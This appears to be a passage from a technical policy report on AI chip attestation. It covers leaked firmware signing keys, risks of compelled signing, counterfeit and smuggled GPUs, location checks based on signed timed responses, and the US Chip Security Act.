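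Some products use the wrong key even though no key has leaked. Binarly found Supermicro servers whose BMC root of trust accepts firmware signed with a test key. Supermicro replied that the key hadn't leaked and was protected in the same way as a production key. Matrosov and Pagani accept that it hadn't leaked but dispute that it was protected that well. They add that AMD's flawed microcode check used a public example key from a NIST publication.

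No similar leak of firmware keys appears to have become public in 2026. Ivanov (2026) described another way around Supermicro's BMC firmware checks that January, but it exploited a design flaw rather than a leaked key.

### Stolen device identities

All these cases concern the signing of boot firmware or drivers. There appear to be no public reports of a key stolen from an authority that certifies server components. This is only weak evidence that none has been stolen, because a thief can copy a key without removing it, and a certificate forged with the copy looks the same as a real one.

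The closest parallel is HDCP, the copy protection for video connections. According to Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a central authority used one secret master key to generate every device's private key. Somebody published the master key in 2010, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel Confirms That HDCP Master Key is Cracked* quotes Intel confirming that the published key produced working device keys. In a 2024 talk at 38C3, *The master key*, the people responsible said they had derived the key themselves. Revoking individual devices can't contain such a loss, because an attacker can always generate another device key. Nobody can calculate the authority's key from the devices' keys with the signatures that DICE certificates use, but someone who stole the authority's key could also create new identities until verifiers stopped trusting the authority.

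Attestation keys stored on Android phones have also leaked. Many phones in a production batch share one key so that it doesn't identify a person's phone. Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys, according to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, and people now trade them online. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, and community reports suggest that a traded key often works for a few days to two weeks. Revoking a key also stops the legitimate phones in the batch from passing attestation, so Android is moving to short-lived certificates that each phone downloads.

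When devices share an attestation key, a single unpatched device can also make a firmware fix useless. Swissbit, which makes security keys for logging in to accounts, patched a flaw in October 2024. The following July, Germany's cybersecurity agency told the company that someone with specialised equipment could still extract the shared key from an unpatched device. A forger could then imitate any device in the series, patched or not, so Swissbit told organisations in *Security Advisory SB-2025-01* (2025) to stop trusting that series' attestation.

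Even the theft of one device's key can have wide effects if many verifiers accept any genuine device. In March 2025 the research firm Security Explorations showed the chip company Kigen that it had extracted the identity key from a Kigen eSIM, a chip that stores a phone's mobile subscription. The firm's *eSIM security* reports that this one identity was enough to download unencrypted subscription profiles from several mobile operators, including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. Kigen (2025) says most such chips are not vulnerable and its software now blocks the installation route involved.

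### Why some keys are hard to replace

A chip's boot code needs a trusted public key before it can check any firmware. Designers put that key or its hash in ROM or fuses so that an intruder can't change it. The manufacturer can't change it either, so every MSI board whose Boot Guard key leaked will keep accepting firmware signed with that key.

Spare key slots let a manufacturer replace a stolen signing key if the chip's designer includes them from the start. The chip stores hashes of several public keys, each with a fuse bit that can block it. After a theft, the manufacturer signs an update with the next key, and installing the update blows the fuse bit for the stolen one. However, a chip that never receives the update still accepts the stolen key, and an owner who has a copy of that key has a strong reason to avoid the update.

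A certificate authority's key is easier to replace because verifiers store the matching root certificate and can update their software. Android introduced a new attestation root in February 2026, and phones that get their certificates online used only that root from 10 April, according to Bayton. A server chip with a permanent factory certificate would need another way to get a new certificate.

Revocation also depends on verifiers checking for it. Nikon revoked the certificates that let its Z6 III cameras sign photographs as authentic, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) found that online tools still accepted the signatures, even though code for checking revocation was available to the tools' developers.

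### Protecting keys and recording signatures

In several of the leaks, the private keys were in ordinary files. A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that signs data without releasing its key. If a manufacturer keeps its key in an HSM, stealing the company's files would not expose the key. The manufacturer can also keep the HSM disconnected from its network and require two employees to operate it. However, an intruder who tampers with a release before the employees sign it can still get a valid signature.

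A manufacturer also has to decide how many keys to use. Binarly counted 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and six in Acer's. Fewer keys are easier to guard, but the theft of any one then affects more products.

Split signing divides one key into shares, and a minimum number of holders must cooperate to sign. Suppose three holders each have a share, any two can sign, and each share has an independent chance p of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least two shares is:

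3p² − 2p³

If p is 5%, the result is about 0.7%. The chances aren't independent if all three holders use the same software or answer to the same government.

A transparency log makes misuse easier to detect. Each time the manufacturer signs something, it adds an entry to a public, append-only list. The log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash represents the whole list. To prove that a certificate is among a million entries, the log supplies about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is roughly a million), or 640 bytes with a 256-bit hash.

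If verifiers reject anything that isn't in the log, a thief can use a forgery only by publishing it there. After a theft, the manufacturer can also use the log as a trustworthy list of earlier certificates. But a dishonest log operator could show different lists to different people, so independent witnesses have to compare and sign the log's latest value.

### What a government could order a manufacturer to sign

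No case is publicly known in which a government forced a chip maker to sign malicious firmware or a false device certificate. The risk is therefore an argument from what manufacturers are able to do and what the law might require of them. A government could order a manufacturer to:

- sign firmware that spies on the user or reports a false location
- certify keys that no real chip holds, so that software can answer for chips that don't exist
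- publish a reference value for altered firmware
- hand over device secrets, if it keeps any, as AMD probably does
- revoke the certificates of a rival country's chips, or refuse to sign updates for them

The nearest precedent for compelled signing involves an iPhone. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act of 1789, to help investigators by producing signed software that would weaken the phone's passcode protection. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request in March after getting into the phone another way, so no appeal court decided whether the law allowed the order.

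Other countries have laws that are broader as written. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, though it doesn't mention signing keys. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 allows the government to order technology companies, including some equipment makers, to build new capabilities, but not ones that create a systemic weakness. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows the government to give telecommunications operators notices that they are forbidden to disclose. Such secrecy would matter for attestation because a verifier can't distinguish a compelled signature from a voluntary one.

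### Why two countries might distrust each other's manufacturers

Suppose countries A and B agree to limit their AI chips and to check each other through attestation. If B's data centres use chips from A's manufacturers, A has good reason to trust the evidence. But B may fear that A has ordered the manufacturers to add a hidden function that copies B's work or switches the chips off. If B uses chips from its own manufacturers, this fear mostly disappears, but A can't rule out that B's government ordered them to issue false certificates. Buying from a third country helps only if neither A nor B has much influence there.

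A company that wants to hide its chips can relay messages and open hardware cases, but it can't sign as the manufacturer. A government that controls both the data centre and the manufacturer can do all three, because it can compel the manufacturer to sign.

### Testing the proposed remedies

| Remedy | Against compelled firmware | Against a compelled device certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's countersignature | Lets an honest owner refuse it | No effect |
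| Several independent signers | Blocks it unless enough signers agree | Blocks it if the signers can confirm that the chip is real |
| Reproducible builds | Reveal code that is missing from the reviewed source | No effect |
| Transparency log | Reveals the release after signing | Reveals a surplus of certificates, if someone knows how many chips exist |

If A orders its manufacturer to sign a release of Caliptra's firmware that contains spyware, B can refuse to countersign it, and a chip with B's key in its fuses won't start that release. But the countersignature doesn't protect A, because B would willingly countersign firmware that deceives A. Purism's *No Central Signing Keys in PureBoot* argues against using central signing keys at all, a principle the company uses to sell its computers. Avoiding them leaves no central key to steal or commandeer, but a regulator who distrusts the owner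 can no longer use the manufacturer's signature as evidence.

Independent signers suit an agreement between rivals better. If A, B and a neutral country each hold a share and any two can sign, neither rival can approve firmware or block an urgent fix alone. Requiring both A and B to sign would prevent the neutral country from siding with one of them, but either rival could then block every update.

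The signers also need to know what they are signing. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets identical firmware, so each signer can check that the release matches the source it reviewed. A chip maker that wants to keep its source secret could let the signers review and compile it in a guarded room. Reviewers may still miss a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake, and reproducible builds cannot be used to check the chip's circuits.

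False device certificates are the hardest to prevent, because no one can check them by repeating the manufacturing process, as they can check firmware by recompiling it. The signers would need inspectors on the production line to confirm that each new key comes from a finished chip and to compare the number of chips with the number of certificates in the log. For chips made before the inspections began, they would still have to trust the manufacturer.

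## Field evidence on counterfeit, remarked and recycled chips

Even if a manufacturer keeps its keys safe and signs only for real chips, a valid certificate doesn't prove that a chip is new, correctly graded or legally sold. Buyers on the open market can encounter five kinds of bad part:

| Kind | What it is |
|---|---|
| Clone | A copy that somebody makes from the design without permission |
| Relabelled (remarked) part | An older or lower-grade chip with the markings of a better one |
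| Recycled part | A used chip that a seller cleans and offers as new |
| Overproduced part | An extra chip that a contract factory makes beyond the order and sells itself |
| Rejected part | A chip that failed its factory test but reached the market anyway |

All of these except the clone are the original maker's design from its own production line. US defence procurement rules still treat them as counterfeit in many cases. The definition, as quoted by the trade publication I-Connect007, includes used parts represented as new, as well as false grades, serial numbers or date codes. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) puts recycled chips at more than 80% of the counterfeit market, but that figure comes from older work and may not hold for server parts.

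### Reported counterfeits

ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics trade, counted 786 parts in 2023. The total rose to 1,055 in 2024 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*) and fell to 748 in 2025 (Akhoundov, *2025 Annual Report*). One US government batch of 248 parts, apparently fan assemblies, accounts for most of the 2024 increase. About 69% of the parts reported in 2025 were suspected counterfeits, and the rest failed to meet their specification.

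The true number is almost certainly higher, because reporting is voluntary and a buyer has to notice the fraud first. Independent distributors and test laboratories submitted about 80% of the 2025 reports. Component makers submitted 4%, and equipment makers, which include server manufacturers, submitted less than 1%. ERAI also appears to count part types or lots instead of individual chips, so one entry could represent ten chips or ten thousand.

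Global chip sales rose by about 26% in 2025 without a matching rise in reports of counterfeits. Akhoundov suggests this is partly because high-end AI components, which accounted for about 35% of the growth, are harder to counterfeit. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if buyers of AI servers found counterfeits and didn't report them.

Programmable logic was the most frequently reported type, accounting for more than 15% of parts, and the FPGA maker Xilinx was the most targeted brand. Programmable logic tends to have weaker attestation coverage than GPUs, so attestation may be least available for some of the parts that counterfeiters target most.

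### Network equipment, drives and graphics cards

In May 2024 a US judge sentenced Onur Aksoy to 78 months in prison for trafficking in fake Cisco network equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), his companies took in more than $100 million, and some devices ended up in military systems. The devices were typically older, cheaper models, some of them discarded, that counterfeiters in China had altered to look like new, more expensive ones. US customs seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, but Aksoy often reordered from the same supplier.

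The counterfeiters also added components to bypass Cisco's hardware authentication software. A check that runs on the suspect device is vulnerable to this kind of tampering. An outside verifier would be harder to fool, because an older model with its own key could sign only as an older model.

A fraud with used hard drives shows why usage records need protection too. In January 2025, gHacks' *How to verify Seagate hard drives running hours after used-sold-as-new scandal* (2025) reported that at least 50 readers of the German publisher Heise had bought used Seagate drives as new. The sellers changed their methods as buyers learned to spot the fraud:

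| What the sellers changed | What still revealed the fraud |
|---|---|
| They erased the standard usage counters, known as SMART. | FARM, a second log on Seagate drives, still had the real hours. |
| They gave old drives the serial numbers of newer ones. | FARM still had the real hours, and Seagate knew where it had first delivered the number. |
| They altered the total hours in FARM. | The drive kept separate hours for its read heads. |

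Heise's *Ironwolf also affected* reports the serial numbers, and its *Even more sophisticated* reports the altered FARM totals. In May 2025, Seagate staff and Malaysian officials raided a workshop outside Kuala Lumpur and found almost 700 Seagate drives. Workers there had also relabelled used desktop drives as more expensive surveillance models, according to Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*. The used drives sold as new probably came from systems that stored data for the cryptocurrency Chia. Heise estimates that about a million drives came out of such systems, but nobody knows how many of those were sold as new.

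Relabelling also affects consumer graphics cards. TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* describes a technician in China who found older GPUs in three of four faulty cards. In another case, somebody had ground the markings off a GPU and its memory chips and laser-engraved false ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake*. Heise's *Almost perfect forgery* identifies that GPU as a previous-generation RTX 3000 chip. These cases don't indicate how common fakes are, because repair shops see only broken cards.

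Used cards that still work are harder to spot. Chinese police arrested 22 people over GPUs used for cryptocurrency mining that a gang had cleaned and repackaged as new, according to PC Gamer's *Million dollar GPU counterfeiting ring busted by Chinese police*.

### What an identity key detects

A clone fails attestation because copying the circuit doesn't give the copier a certified key. The other four kinds can all have a valid key.

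Attestation detects a relabelled chip only if the chip's certificate, signed report or fuses record its grade. An NVIDIA GPU's verified report includes the GPU model, so an older GPU couldn't pass as a newer one. Finer grades, such as clock speed or temperature rating, may be missing if the factory sorts chips after certifying them.

A recycled chip passes attestation because its original key still works. An overproduced chip passes if the factory gave it a valid identity, and the factory that makes the extra chips may also run the certification equipment. A rejected chip passes if the factory certified it before the final test and nobody revoked the certificate.

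Suppose a broker offers 1,000 chips as new and top-grade. The table shows how many of each kind remain as the buyer adds checks (all numbers are invented).

| Kind | In the batch | After certificate check | After grade check | After sales registry | After ownership records | After usage counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, as described | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Recycled | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 60 | 10 |
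| Relabelled | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overproduced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clones | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 890 | 800 | 660 | 610 |

In the example, the factory certified the overproduced and rejected chips, but the sales registry omits them. Earlier owners had registered 140 of the 200 recycled chips. The usage counter moves in steps of 1,000 hours, and ten of the remaining used chips had run for less than one step.

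With the certificate check alone, the buyer would accept 970 chips, and 370 of them (38%) would not be as described. The later checks can also reject good chips. If 1% of the registry entries were wrong, for example, the buyer would reject about six of the 600 good chips.

### Registries, usage records and retired keys

A registry of sold identities lists every chip the manufacturer has sold, with its public key, grade and first buyer. The chip's designer should control this list, because a dishonest contract factory could otherwise add its surplus chips to it. Simply counting parts can also reveal a problem. Akhoundov reports that the connector maker Omnetics learned that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had made. However, a surplus alone doesn't show whether the extra parts were cloned or overproduced.

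The registry should identify chips by key, because counterfeiters can copy serial numbers, as they did with the hard drives. Manufacturers may object that a registry exposes their customers and sales volumes. They could limit this exposure by answering queries only from someone who can produce a signature from the chip in question.

Detecting recycled chips also requires the registry to record the date of first use and the chip to have a usage counter that neither its owner nor its ordinary firmware can reset. A counter that blows one of 64 fuse bits after every 1,000 hours of use would cover about 7.3 years of continuous use. The chip would have to include the count in its signed evidence. On a chip with Caliptra, a used field-entropy slot would also suggest an earlier owner, but owners don't have to fill these slots.

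When an owner scraps a chip, the registry can mark its key as retired. This would have helped against people who resell discarded equipment, if buyers checked the registry. The chip could instead destroy its key, which works even if buyers don't check, but also stops honest refurbishers from proving what they sell. For a chip with years of life left, marking the key as "used" is probably better.

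Each sale also needs a check. The seller releases the chip in the registry, the buyer challenges the chip, and the registry records the new owner only if the chip's signature is valid. The Trusted Computing Group describes a similar idea for shipping, in which each step can go into a cryptographic record. If a sale is not registered, the next buyer will find that the seller is not the registered owner, which could equally be the result of theft or missing paperwork.

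### Fingerprints, ageing sensors and inspection

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can supply Caliptra's obfuscation key. PUFs often use SRAM, a fast memory in which each cell tends to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, each time it powers on. Manufacturing differences make the pattern vary from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint.

The fingerprint changes slightly from one start to the next. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues measured this on 28 boards covering two related microcontroller models in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026). They took an average fingerprint of each board at 25 °C and compared new readings with it. On average, 3.9% of the bits differed for one model and 4.2% for the other. At 50 °C the averages rose to 5.4% and 7.7%, and the worst reading differed by 11.4%.

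Two different chips should differ in about half their bits, so even the worst reading leaves a wide margin. Suppose a verifier compares 256 bits and accepts up to 64 differences. If the bits are independent and unbiased, a different chip would show 128 differences on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a false match would be extremely unlikely. Real cells are less random than that. *DUFT* (2026) measured only 0.41 to 0.45 bits of unpredictability per cell, so a designer would need more than two cells for each bit of a secret key.

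A key has to come out the same every time, so the chip also needs error correction. Choosing the steadiest cells makes this easier. With this method, *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that 1% of bits flipped under normal conditions, 1.33% at high temperature and 1.67% after five hours of operation. These are bit error rates, and a chip fails only when the errors exceed what the code can correct. *DUFT* also found that errors cluster, so a designer who assumed they were independent would have provided too little correction.

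A PUF makes a key harder to copy, but it doesn't detect more kinds of counterfeit than a stored identity key does, because a recycled or overproduced chip also has a valid fingerprint. In the example, a PUF would catch the same 30 clones that a stored key catches.

Ageing sensors are designed to detect recycled chips. Transistors slow down with use, so a small oscillator built from them runs at a lower frequency in an old chip. Oscillators also differ in frequency when new, which limited the accuracy of an earlier method, according to *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022). *Unsupervised Recycled FPGA Detection Using Symmetry Analysis* (2023) reports effective detection with about half the computation, but tested only ten commercial devices. Even with no errors on ten devices, the true error rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

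False alarms matter as much as missed chips. If a sensor caught 90% of used chips but wrongly flagged 5% of new ones, a buyer of the example batch would find 180 of the 200 recycled chips and reject 30 of the 600 good ones. A usage counter avoids this uncertainty, but the designer has to build it into the chip in advance.

Optical and X-ray inspection can reveal sanded surfaces, false markings or the wrong chip inside a package, even in parts with no cryptographic key. According to *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019), most detection methods address only one kind of counterfeit. Electrical tests have a particularly poor record. Of the suspected counterfeits that Akhoundov examined for 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two thirds of those with a result had passed. That share isn't a reliable estimate of the miss rate, because ERAI doesn't class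 a part as a suspected counterfeit for an electrical failure alone, and many reports leave out tests that the part passed.

### Smuggled AI chips are usually genuine

Smugglers often disguise expensive parts as cheap ones, the reverse of what counterfeiters do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, from December 2025, describes a case involving at least $160 million of NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs. Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. A complaint against Fanyue Gong alleges that workers in US warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts.

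Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone altered the GPUs, so they would presumably have passed NVIDIA's attestation in China just as they would have in Texas. According to The Wire China, Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 of them from Lenovo, which called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork.

Malaysian customs found similar false declarations in 2026. On 5 June, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 AI servers declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. They found another 30 on 15 October and suspect the same group, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the second shipment's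 papers listed electrical components. Attestation could help customs officers identify the real model of a falsely labelled GPU, but only if they can power up the server, because a GPU without power can't respond to a challenge.

A US indictment from March 2026 describes a case in which attestation could have helped more. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants diverted many of them to China. For inspections, they allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. The defendants are presumed innocent.

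The replicas couldn't sign anything, so an inspector who asked each server to sign a challenge would have exposed them. To pass that check, the owner would have had to relay answers from the real servers in China, which is harder than moving a sticker.

With a registry, investigators could have traced a seized GPU to its first buyer and seen where the declared chain of sales ended. But smugglers who lie to sellers can also lie to a registry, and a regulator cannot tell that a genuine chip has left the country if nobody has seized or challenged it.

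## Attestation in AI chip governance: location checks, the Chip Security Act and licensing proposals

A regulator that regularly challenged exported chips could learn that some were missing without waiting for a customs seizure. NVIDIA already offers software that could carry such challenges, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that some foreign customers will have to use it. Three days later, a US bill that could legally require location checks completed one of its last steps in Congress.

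### Fleet Intelligence and the customers who must use it

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for GPU owners, was voluntary when the company presented it in December 2025. According to NVIDIA, the agent on each server streams readings to the company's cloud service and never changes the server's settings. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that NVIDIA couldn't use the service to switch off a smuggled GPU, though the data might help the company work out how the GPU was smuggled.

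Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so it could monitor chips like the H100s and H200s in the Hsu smuggling case but not verify their identity. The H100 can nonetheless sign an attestation report.

The new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. NVIDIA says the tool will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Much is still undisclosed:

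| Question | What NVIDIA has announced | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to use it? | Neoclouds outside the United States | Whether this includes chips they already own |
| When does it start? | Nothing | The date |
| How does it find a chip? | It verifies location | The method |
| How many chips does it cover? | More than 100,000 data-centre GPUs | How many of them can attest, and in which countries |
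| What does BIS receive? | Verification for its audits | Whether that means signed evidence or a summary |
| What if a customer refuses? | NVIDIA will keep visiting customer sites | Procedures and penalties |

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the date and method are missing, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* points out that the penalties are missing.

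Fleet Intelligence covers a small share of the GPUs in use. NVIDIA's cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under US criminal investigation over suspected smuggling, imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg and cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). That is more than a sixth of the Fleet Intelligence total. NVIDIA says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

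It is also unclear what kind of location evidence the tool produces. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server telemetry and communication delays. NVIDIA's technical description mentions only "compute zones", groups of servers that the owner has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If the location comes from enrolment, an owner could enrol a server under the wrong site, whereas a check that timed the chip's responses would be much harder to cheat.

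### How a response time limits the distance

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate an AI chip. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, the signals often can't get through data centre walls, and a chip's owner can fake them. The main alternative uses trusted servers at known locations, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes.

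Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The nearest large part of China to Kuala Lumpur is the island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, so a chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds isn't in China. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables don't run straight and the chip needs time to sign. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but subtracting nothing is safer, because the limit is no longer reliable if the verifier subtracts too much.

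The chip has to sign its reply, because otherwise the landmark would only measure the distance to whatever computer answered. As in other attestation, the signature has to cover a fresh nonce and come from the key registered for that chip. Otherwise the owner could replay a stored answer or have another genuine GPU near the landmark respond.

The table shows what a landmark in Kuala Lumpur could conclude about a chip that takes 6 milliseconds to sign. The times are illustrative.

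| Case | Response time | Greatest distance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is 400 km away by cable | 10 ms | 1,000 km | Not in China |
| The same chip is on a congested network | 25 ms | 2,500 km | Unclear, so the landmark tries again |
| The chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away | At least 31 ms | At least 3,100 km | Unclear, however often the landmark tries |
| The chip is in Shenzhen and answers through a server in Kuala Lumpur | At least 31 ms | At least 3,100 km | As above |
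| The owner has copied the chip's key to a computer near the landmark | 2 ms | 200 km | "Not in China", which may be false |
| The chip doesn't answer | None | None | Unknown |

A long-distance relay defeats ordinary attestation, but it can't help the owner pass a timing check, because the signal still has to make the whole journey. Adding delay can't help either, since it only makes the chip look further away. Timing can therefore prove only that a chip is near a landmark, not that it is far from one. A slow answer from Shenzhen looks the same as a slow answer from a badly connected site in Malaysia. A regulator would have to require owners to give at least one fast answer in each period. It would also have to place landmarks close enough for honest owners to do this.

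The 200 km figure assumes that the signal travels by fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of radio links could answer faster than fibre allows. To allow for this, the verifier would have to set the limit for a 10-millisecond answer at 1,500 km. That still excludes China in this example, but it wouldn't if the site were in northern Vietnam.

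The copied key is the more serious weakness. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key, and propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. The fingerprint check would also have to be quick, because a slow one would make the distance limit useless.

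### What location checks would cost

Location checks based on response time don't need a new chip. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated them on H100s, using rented Google servers as landmarks. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that chip makers could add them in software in the near future, and estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

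A later IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, is higher. It is for 100 to 500 dedicated landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The earlier estimate probably assumes fewer landmarks or the use of existing servers. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the chips, such as the GB300 processors in the Megaspeed records, which were worth about $787 million.

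The most recent comparison, from September 2026, is by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It compared the two methods CSET considered best, timed ("ping-based") checks and physical inspections. CSET found ping-based checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

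### The Chip Security Act as of 4 December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report. As of 4 December Congress hadn't released the final text or passed the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

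Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that it covered advanced chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Later versions changed the deadline and the methods that count:

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What the chips would need |
|---|---|---|
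| May 2025 | 180 days | A security mechanism, such as location checks through a server |
| August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification, before export |
| March 2026 | One year | Any of several mechanisms, including on-site audits and ping-based checks |

The August version comes from the House Rules Committee (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) is the main source here for the March version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved. Eastland's sources said the bills attached to the defence package had changed very little in the final negotiations, so the Act probably still gives the Commerce Department this choice of methods. Her summary mentions "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

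This choice determines whether the Act involves attestation. Commerce could require a signed, timed response from each chip or accept audits alone. Another draft at the House Rules Committee would have accepted periodic certifications from US-headquartered companies that they had accounted for all their chips. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can prepare, as the defendants in the March 2026 indictment allegedly did with their replica servers. Random dates would help, as would requiring the auditor to challenge each chip.

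Supporters of the Chip Security Act at the CAIS Action Fund stress that its text forbids backdoors. According to Infobae, which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, the Act would reveal where chips are but wouldn't allow anyone to disable them.

### Who supports the Act and who objects

The sponsors argued from the start that the necessary technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, disagreed. In July 2025 it and other signatories called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in a letter to Congress and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 it opposed the bill, saying the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable.

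NVIDIA's position has been less clear. According to Freedom Bunker, former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that in 2025 the company had said the location requirement was impossible to meet without entirely new technology, and that even then the checks would be easy to spoof. Yet in December 2025 NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet its requirements but never said so in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment on his account.

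The warning about spoofing is fair if the tool relies on a location that the owner enters, or on an internet address, which a relay can disguise. It is much weaker if the chip signs timed responses, because the owner would have to extract the chip's key to fake them. The H100 demonstration is evidence against the claim that tracking needs new technology.

The objection about trust is harder to dismiss. Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips in 2025, and Transformer suggests that the tracking bill had added to their concerns. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. Timed checks need neither, and they don't expose the data on the chip. But foreign customers might still worry about what the US government would ask of the manufacturer next, especially since the government could order it to sign altered firmware. If these customers turned to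 Huawei, the US would lose the sales and the ability to check their chips. This is less likely for now because Huawei's chips are well behind NVIDIA's.

The announcement of 30 November brought NVIDIA closer to the position of the Chip Security Act's sponsors. The announcement is still narrower than the Act, which would cover exported chips regardless of who buys them.

### What more demanding proposals would need

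IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sorts checks by whether they establish where the chips are, who has access to them or what they are doing. Attestation is most useful for establishing where they are. A GPU in Malaysia can pass every location check while a customer in Shenzhen rents it over the internet to train a model. The US government addressed such rentals with separate rules in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

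The table lists governance proposals roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Proposal | What DICE, SPDM and Caliptra can supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of exported chips | A certified key in each chip and a signed answer to a challenge | A registry of keys and owners |
| Location checks | The same signed answer | Landmarks, predictable signing times and stronger protection against key copying |
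| Operating licences | An identity for the licence to name, and protection of the firmware that enforces it | A licence check inside the GPU and a service that issues licences |
| Limits on cluster size | Authentication between chips and keys for their links | Firmware that refuses other links, and control over ordinary networks |
| Verification of training | Evidence of which firmware started | Trustworthy records of the work, and a way to check them |
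| Verification of international agreements | Evidence that each country can check | Agreed verifiers, inspections and oversight of manufacturers |

An inventory is the most realistic first step because many GPUs already have the key it requires. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. The registry would also give the regulator the list of keys needed to detect when a chip stops responding.

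### Operating licences

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. He hasn't published a technical design, but one could work like this:

1. At start-up, the chip generates a nonce and sends it to the licensing authority with a signature.
2. The authority looks up the chip's key in its registry. If the chip is where it should be, the authority signs a licence that contains the key, the nonce and a number of operating hours.
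3. The chip checks the licence with a public key fixed in its hardware and starts work.
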